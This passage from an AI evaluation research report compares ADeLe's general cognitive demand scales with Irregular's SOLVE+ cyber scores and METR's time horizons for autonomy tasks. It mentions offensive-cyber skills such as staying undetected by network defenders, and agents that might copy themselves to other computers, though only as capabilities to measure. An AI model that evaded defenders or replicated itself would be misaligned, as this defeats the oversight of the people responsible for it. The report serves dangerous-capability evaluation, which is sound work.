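A total can hide the reason a model fails. Suppose a step scores 6.0 for exploit development and 3.0 for operational security, which gives a total of 6.05. If a model can handle exploit development up to level 7 but operational security only up to level 1, an evaluator who compares its strongest ability with the total would judge it capable of the step. But the model will probably fail, because defenders will notice it. ADeLe scores each demand separately, so it would show this gap if it had a scale for staying undetected.

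In an earlier note for its partners, also called *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular warns that the combined score may be misleading and recommends reading the capability scores separately. Read that way, the scores also form a demand profile, but on different scales.

Irregular's formula could help with a weakness in ADeLe, because it treats one large gap between demand and ability as a likely cause of failure, which an average doesn't. In the toy example from earlier sections, the model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and the task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues' simple formula gives a 57% chance of success, although the second demand should make the model fail. Subtracting each ability from the matching demand gives gaps of −1, 2, −3 and −2. Adding the exponentials of these gaps and taking the logarithm gives 2.07, which a logistic curve converts into an 11% chance of success.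 Combining the gaps this way would need testing, and with 18 scales it could be too pessimistic, because many small contributions add up.

### What each set of scales leaves out

The table matches the six capabilities with the ADeLe scales whose definitions come closest.

| SOLVE+ capability | Closest ADeLe scales | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research | Formal Sciences; Logical Reasoning; Attention and Scan | Little, apart from specialist security knowledge |
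| Exploit development | Formal Sciences; Logical Reasoning; Critical Thinking Processes | Testing and repairing an exploit on a running system |
| Reconnaissance | Attention and Scan; Identifying Relevant Information | Choosing where to search next as findings open new possibilities |
| Operational security | Mind Modelling and Social Cognition, in part | Acting without being noticed |
| Social engineering | Mind Modelling and Social Cognition; Verbal Expression | Keeping a false identity consistent over many exchanges |
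| Planning and orchestration | Critical Thinking Processes; Volume | Keeping a plan and a picture of the network up to date |

Mind Modelling covers reasoning about what a defender would notice, but an agent also has to act on that reasoning at every step, even when a quicker, noisier method is available. Volume reflects how long an operation is, but a long, repetitive job can have the same Volume as one in which every step depends on the last. ADeLe also leaves out planning and memory, the abilities that orchestration relies on most.

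The knowledge scales also fit security tasks poorly. Zhou and colleagues define applied sciences as including engineering "except IT", so computing falls under the formal sciences scale, along with pure mathematics. A model can therefore score higher on that scale without learning anything about security.

ADeLe also has little room at the top of its scale. It sets levels by the share of people who could do a task, so if one person in 1,000 had the basic skills of a newcomer to security research, even an easy SOLVE+ task would be at level 4. Ratings stop at 5, so nearly the whole range from newcomer to world-class expert would fall within two levels.

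Irregular left software engineering out of SOLVE+ because other benchmarks measure it and including it might dilute the cyber scores. For the same reasons, SOLVE+ doesn't score malware development separately, but splits it into ordinary programming, which it leaves out, and security skills, which it scores under other headings. This is reasonable for identifying what is distinctive about a cyber task. But a model can fail a step because it can't write a large program that works, and no SOLVE+ score would measure that demand.

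General scales also separate knowledge from the ability to use it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines knowledge tests, hacking puzzles and simulated networks, found that a model's knowledge of security doesn't imply that it can attack or defend. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* shows the same pattern in four open-weight models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the cyber part of WMDP and had ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public collection from past competitions.

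| Model | Knowledge questions | Puzzles solved, of 40 | Easy, of 14 | Medium, of 18 | Hard, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The model with the highest score on the knowledge test solved the fewest puzzles, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. A difference of four puzzles among four models can't establish that knowledge is unhelpful, but an evaluator who relied on the knowledge test would have ranked these models in the wrong order. ADeLe would rate the test's questions high on knowledge and low on most kinds of reasoning, which would give the evaluator reason not to use them as a substitute for the puzzles.

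### Do SOLVE scores predict which tasks a model passes?

To turn results into a capability level, Irregular runs each task several times, groups the tasks by difficulty and plots the success rate for each group. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* defines the level as the difficulty at which this curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. ADeLe uses the same kind of curve but with a success rate of 50%.

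The success rate used to define a model's level can matter more than the choice of scales. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks at difficulty 4, 30% at difficulty 6 and 5% at difficulty 8. Interpolating linearly, its level is 7.6 at a 10% success rate and 4.7 at 50%. By Irregular's bands, 7.6 is an expert's level and 4.7 is an experienced researcher's. The 10% rate suits harms that need only one success, but it requires more runs, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts can easily fail five in a row.

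This procedure assumes that tasks with higher scores are harder for models, but little published evidence supports this. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* has the closest data, reporting results on private puzzles in three tiers of difficulty. Success on the easy and medium tiers rose steadily over 18 months. Success on the hard tier, which Irregular built using SOLVE, stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached about 60% by late autumn.

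That is roughly what we would expect if SOLVE puts tasks in the right order. But each point on the curves averages several models, and the models and their scaffolds changed over time. Irregular doesn't report whether a puzzle scored 7.5 is harder for a given model than one scored 7.0, or how well the scores predict results on held-out tasks. There appear to be no published AUROC or calibration figures for SOLVE or SOLVE+, whereas ADeLe has both for ordinary benchmarks.

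Scores based on human difficulty may also order tasks wrongly for models. Cybench's labels reflect how quickly human teams solved each puzzle, and three of Meta's four models had a higher success rate on its hard puzzles than on its medium ones. This is weak evidence against the labels, because each of those three models solved only one of the eight hard puzzles. The results do support the labels for easy puzzles, since every model solved between 43% and 64% of them and a far smaller share of the rest. Irregular itself considers it unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for humans and AI models, and expects that it could differ.

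Irregular makes a second assumption when it interprets the scores as uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what its user could do alone. It assumes that a model that completes a step at expert level gives its user an expert's capability for that step. This is more plausible in cyber operations than in biology, where novices with access to strong models still had to do the laboratory work themselves. An agent can complete a cyber step on its own, although the user may still have to set up the agent, choose a target and notice when something goes wrong.

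### Where agents get stuck

Pass rates give little information when agents fail almost every task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by introducing DeepRed, a benchmark that gives partial credit. It uses public solutions to divide each of ten puzzles into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or gaining a first foothold. In early trials, no agent finished any of the puzzles. With checkpoints, the ten models' average scores ranged from 5% to 35%.

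The checkpoints were clear enough for people to apply consistently. In a sample of 60 runs, human raters' agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best pair of language models, one summarising the run and one judging the summary, reached 0.72 agreement with the humans. With one summariser, agreement fell below chance whichever model did the judging. An evaluator who automates this kind of marking therefore has to check it against human ratings first.

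Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that most of the agents could use the tools and gather basic information, but failed when they had to connect observations from several steps or abandon a plan that wasn't working. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of at most 60 steps, then tended to repeat failed commands or start again. They seldom saved what they had found. These are failures of planning and memory. The models were relatively cheap and all ran in the same scaffold, so stronger agents may have overcome some of these problems.

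Checkpoints could give ADeLe more to predict, because an annotator can rate each one separately. But an agent that gets stuck at the second checkpoint also scores zero on the third, which it never attempted. A predictor trained on these scores would learn to treat late checkpoints as hard simply because they come late.

Meta avoided this in a test on ten practice machines by supplying the correct result whenever an agent failed a step and letting it continue. None of the four models fully broke into any machine, but on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. This method measures each step more fairly, but agents no longer need to recover from their own mistakes.

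Comparing a model's results on individual steps with its results on the whole chain would show whether orchestration is a separate demand. If a model passes each of five steps 80% of the time when given the correct earlier results, it should complete the whole chain about 33% of the time, assuming independent errors. If it completes the chain only 5% of the time, the difficulty of the individual steps doesn't account for all the failures.

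Without this comparison, failures on long operations are ambiguous. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth similar to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on single tasks, but completed none of the multi-stage operations in Irregular's private tests, where the other three did better. Irregular attributes the gap to sustained execution over long chains of steps. But GLM-5.2 was also less reliable in general, and errors compound over a long operation as they do in a long laboratory procedure. Lowering a model's success rate from 90% to 80% per step cuts its chance of completing ten steps from 35% to 11%.

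Neither DeepRed nor an ordinary capture-the-flag puzzle tests whether an agent can avoid detection, because no defender is watching. The operations in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the suite on which GLM-5.2 failed, include simulated employees, some more security-aware than others, and monitoring tools that respond to the agent. Even with a good scale, an evaluator needs tasks like these to find out whether operational security predicts failure.

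### Memorised solutions

Many hacking puzzles come from public competitions, and people often post solutions online afterwards, which models can learn from in training. A puzzle scored 8 on SOLVE+ keeps that score after a solution appears, even though it may have become easy for models. ADeLe's Atypicality scale is meant to capture this effect, but an annotator can only guess whether a puzzle was in a model's training data.

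In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 puzzles from Cybench and another public collection without changing their logic. They made 23 variants of each puzzle and checked that the original solution method still worked. Nine models in 13 configurations then attempted every version five times.

| Version of the puzzle | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| As published | 98.0% |
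| Every name in the code changed | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with names changed as well | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation tool applied | 28.4% |

The average for the obfuscated puzzles overstates how well the model handles obfuscation. In three of the 16 puzzles, the model only has to run the program it receives, which obfuscation does not affect. If every attempt at those three succeeded, the success rate on the other 13 was about 12%.

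Changing every name had almost no effect, so the models probably weren't relying on memory of the code's exact text. They could still have remembered the method, which stayed the same in every version. Honarvar and colleagues also chose puzzles that strong models could already solve reliably, and memory could do little to raise a 98% success rate. The experiment therefore can't rule out memorisation on harder puzzles.

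The larger drops aren't evidence that the models relied on memory either. Adding redundant code makes the relevant lines harder to find, and the models used about twice as many tool commands on the version with all the additions as on the original. Reaching the limit on how much text the model could process accounted for 97.9% of all failures, and submitting wrong answers for 1.1%. The models might have solved some of these puzzles with a higher limit.

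This makes the rewritten puzzles a good test for both scoring systems. An ADeLe annotator should give the versions with added code higher levels for Attention and Scan, Identifying Relevant Information, and Volume, and leave Logical Reasoning and Formal Sciences unchanged. If the levels rose for the renamed versions too, the annotator would be reacting to unfamiliar wording. A SOLVE scorer should raise only the score for reading the code, not the scores for finding the weakness and writing the exploit. There are 384 versions, so rating them on all 18 ADeLe scales would take 6,912 ratings, a small fraction of the number in the original battery.

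A better test of memorisation would pair each public puzzle with a new one that has the same levels on every scale except Atypicality. If models did much better on the public puzzles, memory would be the likely reason. Existing results allow only a rougher comparison. The best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and Irregular has since described the benchmark as practically solved. Success on Irregular's hard private puzzles also rose sharply in 2025, which remembered solutions can't easily explain. But the private and public puzzles differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much memory contributed to the Cybench scores.

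### Using both sets of scales

General scales are most useful when an evaluator has to compare domains. If a new model's logical reasoning has improved by a level, its results may improve on both virology questions and hacking puzzles, and the evaluator knows which tests to repeat first. A higher score for operational security would not help the evaluator choose which biology tests to repeat. General scales are also faster to apply, since a language model can rate thousands of tasks in the time a security expert needs to study a few.

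Cyber-specific scales are more useful within the cyber domain. Two operations can require the same reasoning and computing knowledge even though one takes place on an unmonitored network and the other under constant surveillance. ADeLe might give them nearly the same profile, but SOLVE+ would show which steps the surveillance makes harder, and so where a model's help would matter most to an attacker.

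An evaluator with a set of scored operations could test whether the cyber-specific scales also improve prediction. One assessor would use the ADeLe levels for each step, another the SOLVE+ scores, and a third both, and all three would forecast results on the same held-back steps. A few dozen steps would be too few to fit more than 20 ratings at once, so the third assessor should start with the handful that predict best individually. If it did no better than the first, the expert scoring would still help explain failures but wouldn't be needed to forecast them.

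The two largest gaps in ADeLe may need different remedies. Staying undetected by a network's defenders is specific enough to security that a separate cyber scale makes sense. Orchestration is more general than cyber, because a long laboratory procedure or software project also requires keeping a plan, tracking what has changed and recovering from mistakes. A DeLeAn rubric for orchestration, with examples from several fields, would let evaluators compare that demand across domains, which a cyber-only score can't do.

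## Do general demand scales fit autonomy tasks carried out by agents?

Keeping to a plan and recovering from mistakes matter most in autonomy tasks. An agent that can carry out long projects alone might copy itself to other computers and keep running there, or take over much of the research that produces stronger models.

METR built the best-known collection of these tasks, which are mostly ordinary software jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines three sets with 170 tasks in total. There are 97 software tasks from HCAST, which take a skilled person between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research jobs from RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take at most 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In a typical 56-minute task, the agent sees examples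 of data in two formats, works out how to convert one into the other, and writes a program that does so.

An annotator can rate the instructions for an autonomy task with the DeLeAn rubrics, but the instructions describe only the starting point. The agent then opens files, runs commands and decides how to respond to the results, and much of the difficulty may come from what it finds. ADeLe v1.0 tests models on text questions without tools, and none of the 18 scales listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence covers making a plan or carrying it out.

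### The missing scales

Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed attempts by two agents, one using GPT-4 and the other using o1, and assigned each failure a single cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up, or submitting work without checking it | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
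| Other | 1 | 1 |

Only the errors in calculation and reasoning, 13 of the 63, match ADeLe scales directly. The metacognition scales come close to matching some of the others, since an agent that submits an untested program has misjudged what it knows. But the rubric for Critical Thinking Processes covers regulating one's thoughts to answer a question, not trying another approach when a command fails.

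Repeated mistakes caused more than a third of GPT-4's failures and very few of o1's, so a scale for recovering from errors would probably have helped predict GPT-4's results more than o1's. The comparison is rough because o1 passed more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder.

The ADeLe team writes that the method can be extended to systems that handle images or control robots, and has asked other researchers to help define new versions. No version with scales for agents appears to have come out. The project's page still presents version 1.0, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses the same 18 scales.

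The levels that other researchers have proposed for agents aren't demand levels. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a hierarchy that Ritchie and colleagues derived from the failures of twelve models on 150 tasks. Its levels are, in order, using tools correctly, planning, adapting to surprises, staying consistent with the facts, and common-sense reasoning. Because each level is a different kind of ability, the hierarchy can't represent a task that needs a lot of planning but only simple tools. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Meshkov's scale of task complexity, which is meant for deciding how an agent should divide up a job. Like a demand level, it applies to the task itself, but a single complexity rating can't separate planning from other demands.

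### Volume and the time horizon

To time its tasks, METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it passes half the time. To find it, Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted this curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

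Here t is the human time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. ADeLe's characteristic curve has the same form, with the demand level in place of the logarithm of human time and the ability in place of the logarithm of the horizon. As in ADeLe, an agent's result doesn't depend on which other models METR tested.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the agent passes 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

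Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

ADeLe's Volume scale also rates tasks by how long they take a person. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of 21 models' ADeLe profiles, level 5 means at least 16 hours of work, and above the lowest levels each step up multiplies the time by ten. Level 4 therefore starts at about 1.6 hours and level 3 at about ten minutes.

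Those steps are wide for agent tasks. An agent with a four-hour horizon and the same β would pass 64% of two-hour tasks and 24% of 15-hour tasks, but both are at level 4, so an assessor that knew only the Volume rating would give both the same forecast. An evaluator who has measured times should use them directly instead of converting them into levels.

However, measured times also depend on who does the task. METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained one of its own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. On a scale where each level is a factor of ten, that gap is 0.7 to 1.3 levels. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. AI agents attempted it about 30 times and never fully succeeded, which fits the contractor's time much better than the maintainer's.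 The competent human in Volume's definition could be either person, so a rubric for agent tasks would have to specify how well the person knows the project.

Even among people with similar knowledge of a project, times vary widely. In a note on the statistics of its time horizons, METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody timed successfully, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors are roughly half a Volume level, so a language model's ratings might not be much worse than a single timing. Nobody seems to have checked this by comparing a model's Volume ratings of METR's tasks with the recorded times.

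The two measures also treat repetitive work differently. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. It wants long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a system where every repair reveals a new fault. Volume doesn't distinguish such tasks from a set of separate problems. Length in METR's collection therefore partly reflects planning, which has no demand scale of its own, and a predictor based on human time may do better there than one based on Volume would on ordinary questions.

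Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed for a nonlinear relationship between the two. With 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because people spend a quarter to three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, as Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings.

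*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* finds that the best models' Volume abilities have risen roughly linearly over time. Because the Volume scale is logarithmic, this implies exponential growth in task length, which is what METR found. This is weak evidence that the two measures agree, because nearly all the other ADeLe abilities also rose linearly, and because the strongest models score above level 5, where the battery has no questions.

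### What length leaves unexplained

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for the same agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the agent would have passed all six attempts on only one task in 64.

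Models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. After Kwa and colleagues allowed for task length, the success rates of different models still had an average correlation of 0.38 with each other. Errors in the human times explain some of this, since any model will seem to do surprisingly well on a task whose length METR has overestimated. The rest supports the ADeLe team's claim that one dimension predicts performance less well than many do, but it doesn't show that the missing dimensions are the ones in ADeLe.

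METR used different dimensions. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 "messiness" factors, which METR expected to make real work harder than its tests. Each factor that applied added one point. The table groups the factors by what they describe and lists the closest ADeLe scales.

| Subject | Messiness factors | Closest ADeLe scales |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Scoring isn't fully automatic; scoring rules aren't fully explained; no means of checking is provided; the work must serve an unstated purpose | Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns, in part |
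| Cost of mistakes | A resource can run out; the starting state is hard to restore; an irreversible mistake is likely | None |
| Surroundings | Things change without the agent; several processes need coordination at once; an opponent exploits weaknesses; causes are hard to tell apart | Mind Modelling and Social Cognition; Logical Reasoning, both in part |
| Information and setting | The agent must seek information; the situation is unusual; the task comes from real work | Identifying Relevant Information; Atypicality |
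| Self-change | The agent must modify its own tools or code; it must improve itself lastingly | None |

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After they allowed for task length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation between tasks. A task that scored 8 would have a success rate nearly 40 points lower than a task of the same length with an average score. This trend can't be extended to the research paper, because its estimated score is higher than any in the data.

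Two of the tasks that were hardest for models, relative to task length, show what ADeLe might miss. In both, the agent has to work out a hidden mathematical function and can test it only a limited number of times. The conversion task described earlier also involves inferring a rule from examples, so an annotator might give all three tasks similar levels for abstraction and logical reasoning. Those levels might not reflect that the agent can rerun a conversion program as often as it likes but can't take back a wasted test of the hidden function.

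METR chose the messiness factors partly because staff expected current models to struggle with them, so the scores probably predict those models' results better than other models'. Messy tasks also tend to be long, which makes the effect of messiness hard to separate from the effect of length. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the cleaner tasks, so messiness hadn't stopped models from improving.

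A later analysis of METR's data, from 2026, had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The model explored each task with the same tools as an agent attempting it, then rated it on about 25 factors, nearly all yes-or-no. These included whether the agent could easily check its score, whether it could undo mistakes, whether the work could be split into short pieces, and whether the task resembled what models are trained on. For four models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the analysis then subtracted the success rates predicted by their time-horizon curves from their actual success rates, and looked for factors that correlated with the difference.

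It found only small effects, with wide margins of error, for the three factors chosen in advance as the most promising, and one of those effects pointed in the wrong direction. Among the other factors, only one was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures. That factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

The other factors may still matter. GPT-5.4 didn't see the solutions, some definitions were vague, and yes-or-no ratings discard differences of degree. Errors in the human times also add noise to the quantity the factors were supposed to explain. The analysis tested factors one at a time and corrected for multiple comparisons, whereas METR added up 16 factors. Many small effects could add up to a clear one even if none is detectable alone.

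A more basic problem is that both analyses used a collection of mostly well-specified tasks with automatic scoring. Checkability can't explain much when nearly every task is checkable. A knowledge scale has the same limit on a test where every question needs level 5 knowledge.

METR has since tried tasks that are harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while the time horizon on checkable tasks kept growing. This contrast suggests that checkability matters a great deal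 over a wider range of tasks. But the harder-to-check tasks may also demand more judgment, and developers have trained models heavily on work that a computer can check, so the contrast doesn't separate the effects of checkability, judgment and training.

### Predicting results on coding tasks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the ADeLe approach on agents. It uses public results from four coding benchmarks. Agents have to fix problems in real software projects in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, complete command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and make programs run faster in GSO.

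Language models rated each task on 15 features. Three are close to ADeLe scales: the domain knowledge and logical reasoning required, and atypicality. The others are specific to software, such as how precisely the task describes the error, how hard a solution is to verify, how much of the code the agent has to understand, and how complex the correct change is. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 12 of the features from the problem statement, the tests and a correct solution. GPT-5.4 explored the code to rate the remaining three.

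Ge and colleagues first used item response theory to estimate the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties. They then fitted a weighted sum of the features to the difficulties, which let them estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent had attempted. To forecast an agent's performance on such a task, they compared the agent's ability with the task's estimated difficulty.

The table shows the AUROC of these forecasts. For new tasks, the baseline forecast is each agent's average success rate on other tasks. For new benchmarks, it is the success rate of the underlying model. The upper bound comes from an item-response model fitted to the same results it predicts.

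| Test | Baseline | 15 rated features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The features close about half the gap between the baseline and the upper bound on SWE-bench Verified, and 30% to 39% of the gap in the other five tests. This is useful for designing a benchmark but leaves most of the predictable differences between tasks unexplained.

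These figures aren't comparable with ADeLe's. Zhou and colleagues calculated AUROC for one model at a time, so a predictor that gave every question the same forecast would score 0.5. Ge and colleagues pooled many agents, and a baseline that uses only information about which agents are stronger scores up to 0.73. The improvement over that baseline, between 0.06 and 0.13, is the useful figure for an evaluator who wants to know which tasks a particular agent will pass.

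The information available to raters also matters. On GSO, features rated from the problem statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.710, no better than the baseline. Adding the code and tests raised it only to 0.728, and adding the correct solution raised it to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the problem statement alone gave 0.789, and all the other information added only 0.01. Someone rating autonomy tasks with the DeLeAn rubrics should therefore have the solution and access to the task's files as well as the instructions.

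The choice of rater mattered most on GSO too. Ge and colleagues combined the ratings with embeddings of the text and reached 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main rater and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. On the other three benchmarks, switching raters changed the result by at most 0.02.

The study doesn't settle whether its predictions depend on cognitive demands or on features of the environment. Its ablations remove sources of information, such as the tests or the solution, rather than kinds of demand. A rating based on the solution could reflect difficult reasoning as easily as an awkward codebase. Someone could use Ge and colleagues' published code to repeat the predictions with only knowledge, reasoning and atypicality, then with only the other 12 features, and compare the results.

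### Ability with and without a scaffold

Ge and colleagues also divided each agent's ability into one part for its language model and one for its scaffold, the tools, prompts and control program around the model. The chance of success is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − b)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's contribution, and b is the task's difficulty. If a better scaffold raises θₛ by 1, a task with a 50% chance of success rises to 73%, and one with a 10% chance rises to 23%.

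The method can forecast results for new pairings of models and scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. The upper bound was 0.949. The method needs earlier results for both the model and the scaffold, though not for the two together.

A model's ability and its scaffold's ability may not simply add together. When Ge and colleagues predicted randomly withheld results, adding the two abilities gave an AUROC of 0.939, while using only the larger gave 0.937, so these results barely distinguish the two rules. But under the second rule, a better scaffold would not help a model whose own ability is still higher than the scaffold's. Ge and colleagues also warn that addition may stop working as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

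An ability profile from the ADeLe battery reflects only what the model can do without tools, and tools are unlikely to help equally with every demand. A search engine supplies knowledge, a programming tool does calculations, and a file of notes makes up for limited memory, but none of them helps much with understanding what a colleague wants. An evaluator could run the agent on a few tasks and shift every forecast by the same number of log-odds, but this correction assumes that scaffolds add the same amount on every task.

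For example, suppose a model has an ability of 3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and 5 for logical reasoning, and a task demands level 5 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. The profile predicts that the model will fail for lack of knowledge. If a search tool raised the model's effective knowledge to 5, the agent would have about an even chance of meeting the knowledge demand. For a misuse evaluation, the original profile would understate the danger, because anyone who could give the model a search tool could make up for its lack of knowledge.

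The demand profile should stay the same in this example, because the task still requires the same knowledge and only its source has changed. The ability profile should therefore describe the agent rather than the bare model. Evaluators could measure it by running the battery on the model with and without the scaffold and comparing the abilities on each scale. Using the reduced battery of 6,179 questions would reduce the work. But the comparison wouldn't measure the scaffold's effect on planning or error recovery, because the battery has no tasks that need them.

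Time horizons already reflect the scaffold as well as the model. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, chooses one for each model, and then runs the main tests. This gives a better picture of what an agent can do, but a difference between two models' horizons may partly come from their scaffolds.

### Do cognitive demands add anything to length?

On current evidence, the time a task takes humans is the best starting point for forecasting how agents will do on autonomy tasks, and the case for adding features of the environment is stronger than the case for adding ADeLe's scales. Adding METR's messiness scores to task length improved predictions, at least for models up to mid-2025, and most of the messiness factors have no counterpart in ADeLe. Nobody appears to have rated METR's tasks on all 18 ADeLe scales, so whether the scales would also improve predictions remains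 untested.

Kwa and colleagues noticed that contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools used in METR's code, while models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the project. The formal sciences scale would therefore do little to predict which jobs a strong model fails. The scales for Identifying Relevant Information and for Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns look more useful, because agents often guessed how a tool worked when they could have read its manual.

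Training could also matter more than anything a rater can see in the task. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of bug fixes but few open-ended experiments, the model may pass a bug fix and fail an experiment with the same demand profile, length and clarity of scoring. Atypicality comes closest to measuring this, but raters have to guess what was in the training data, as they do for hacking puzzles.

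One file-search task shows that a plausible demand rating can wrongly predict how an agent will perform. Kwa and colleagues gave every file and folder a meaningless name and made the instructions less specific. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, and an annotator would presumably raise the levels for Attention and Scan and for Volume. Yet o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions named an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. With about 100 runs in total, the rise could be due to chance, but higher ratings imply a lower success rate, so even an unchanged rate would contradict them.

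A fair comparison of human time with ADeLe levels would also include checkability and other features of the environment. It should pool results from many models and hold out whole families of similar tasks, since a predictor could otherwise succeed by recognising near-copies. METR found that even giving each model its own steepness β made forecasts for unseen task families worse than using one shared value, and fitting 18 weights for each model would almost certainly make them worse still.

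The shortage of long tasks is the biggest obstacle. METR's early 2026 collection has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and none takes longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks that take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding public tasks lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because of a few RE-Bench tasks.

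Timing errors affect long tasks most, because people often fail or give up on them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated, and the November update added much longer tasks, for which human completion times were estimated.

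Nineteen long tasks are too few to estimate the separate effects of 18 demands, and finding hundreds more would be very expensive. Evaluators could instead divide long tasks into stages, as the cyber evaluations did with checkpoints, and rate each stage separately. They would still need to run the complete tasks.

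## What can break the link between a model's profile and its result on a hazardous task?

An ability profile records how a model did on ordinary questions, and a demand profile describes the solution an annotator expected. Forecasting a result by comparing the two requires assuming that the model will try its best on the hazardous task, that its knowledge there matches its knowledge elsewhere, and that it will solve the task in the expected way. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the model can do better or worse than forecast.

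### Refusal

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many add separate classifiers that block them. Few questions in the ADeLe battery are likely to trigger either safeguard. Refusals on hazardous tasks usually count as failures, so a profile measured on the battery overstates how well the model will score on those tasks.

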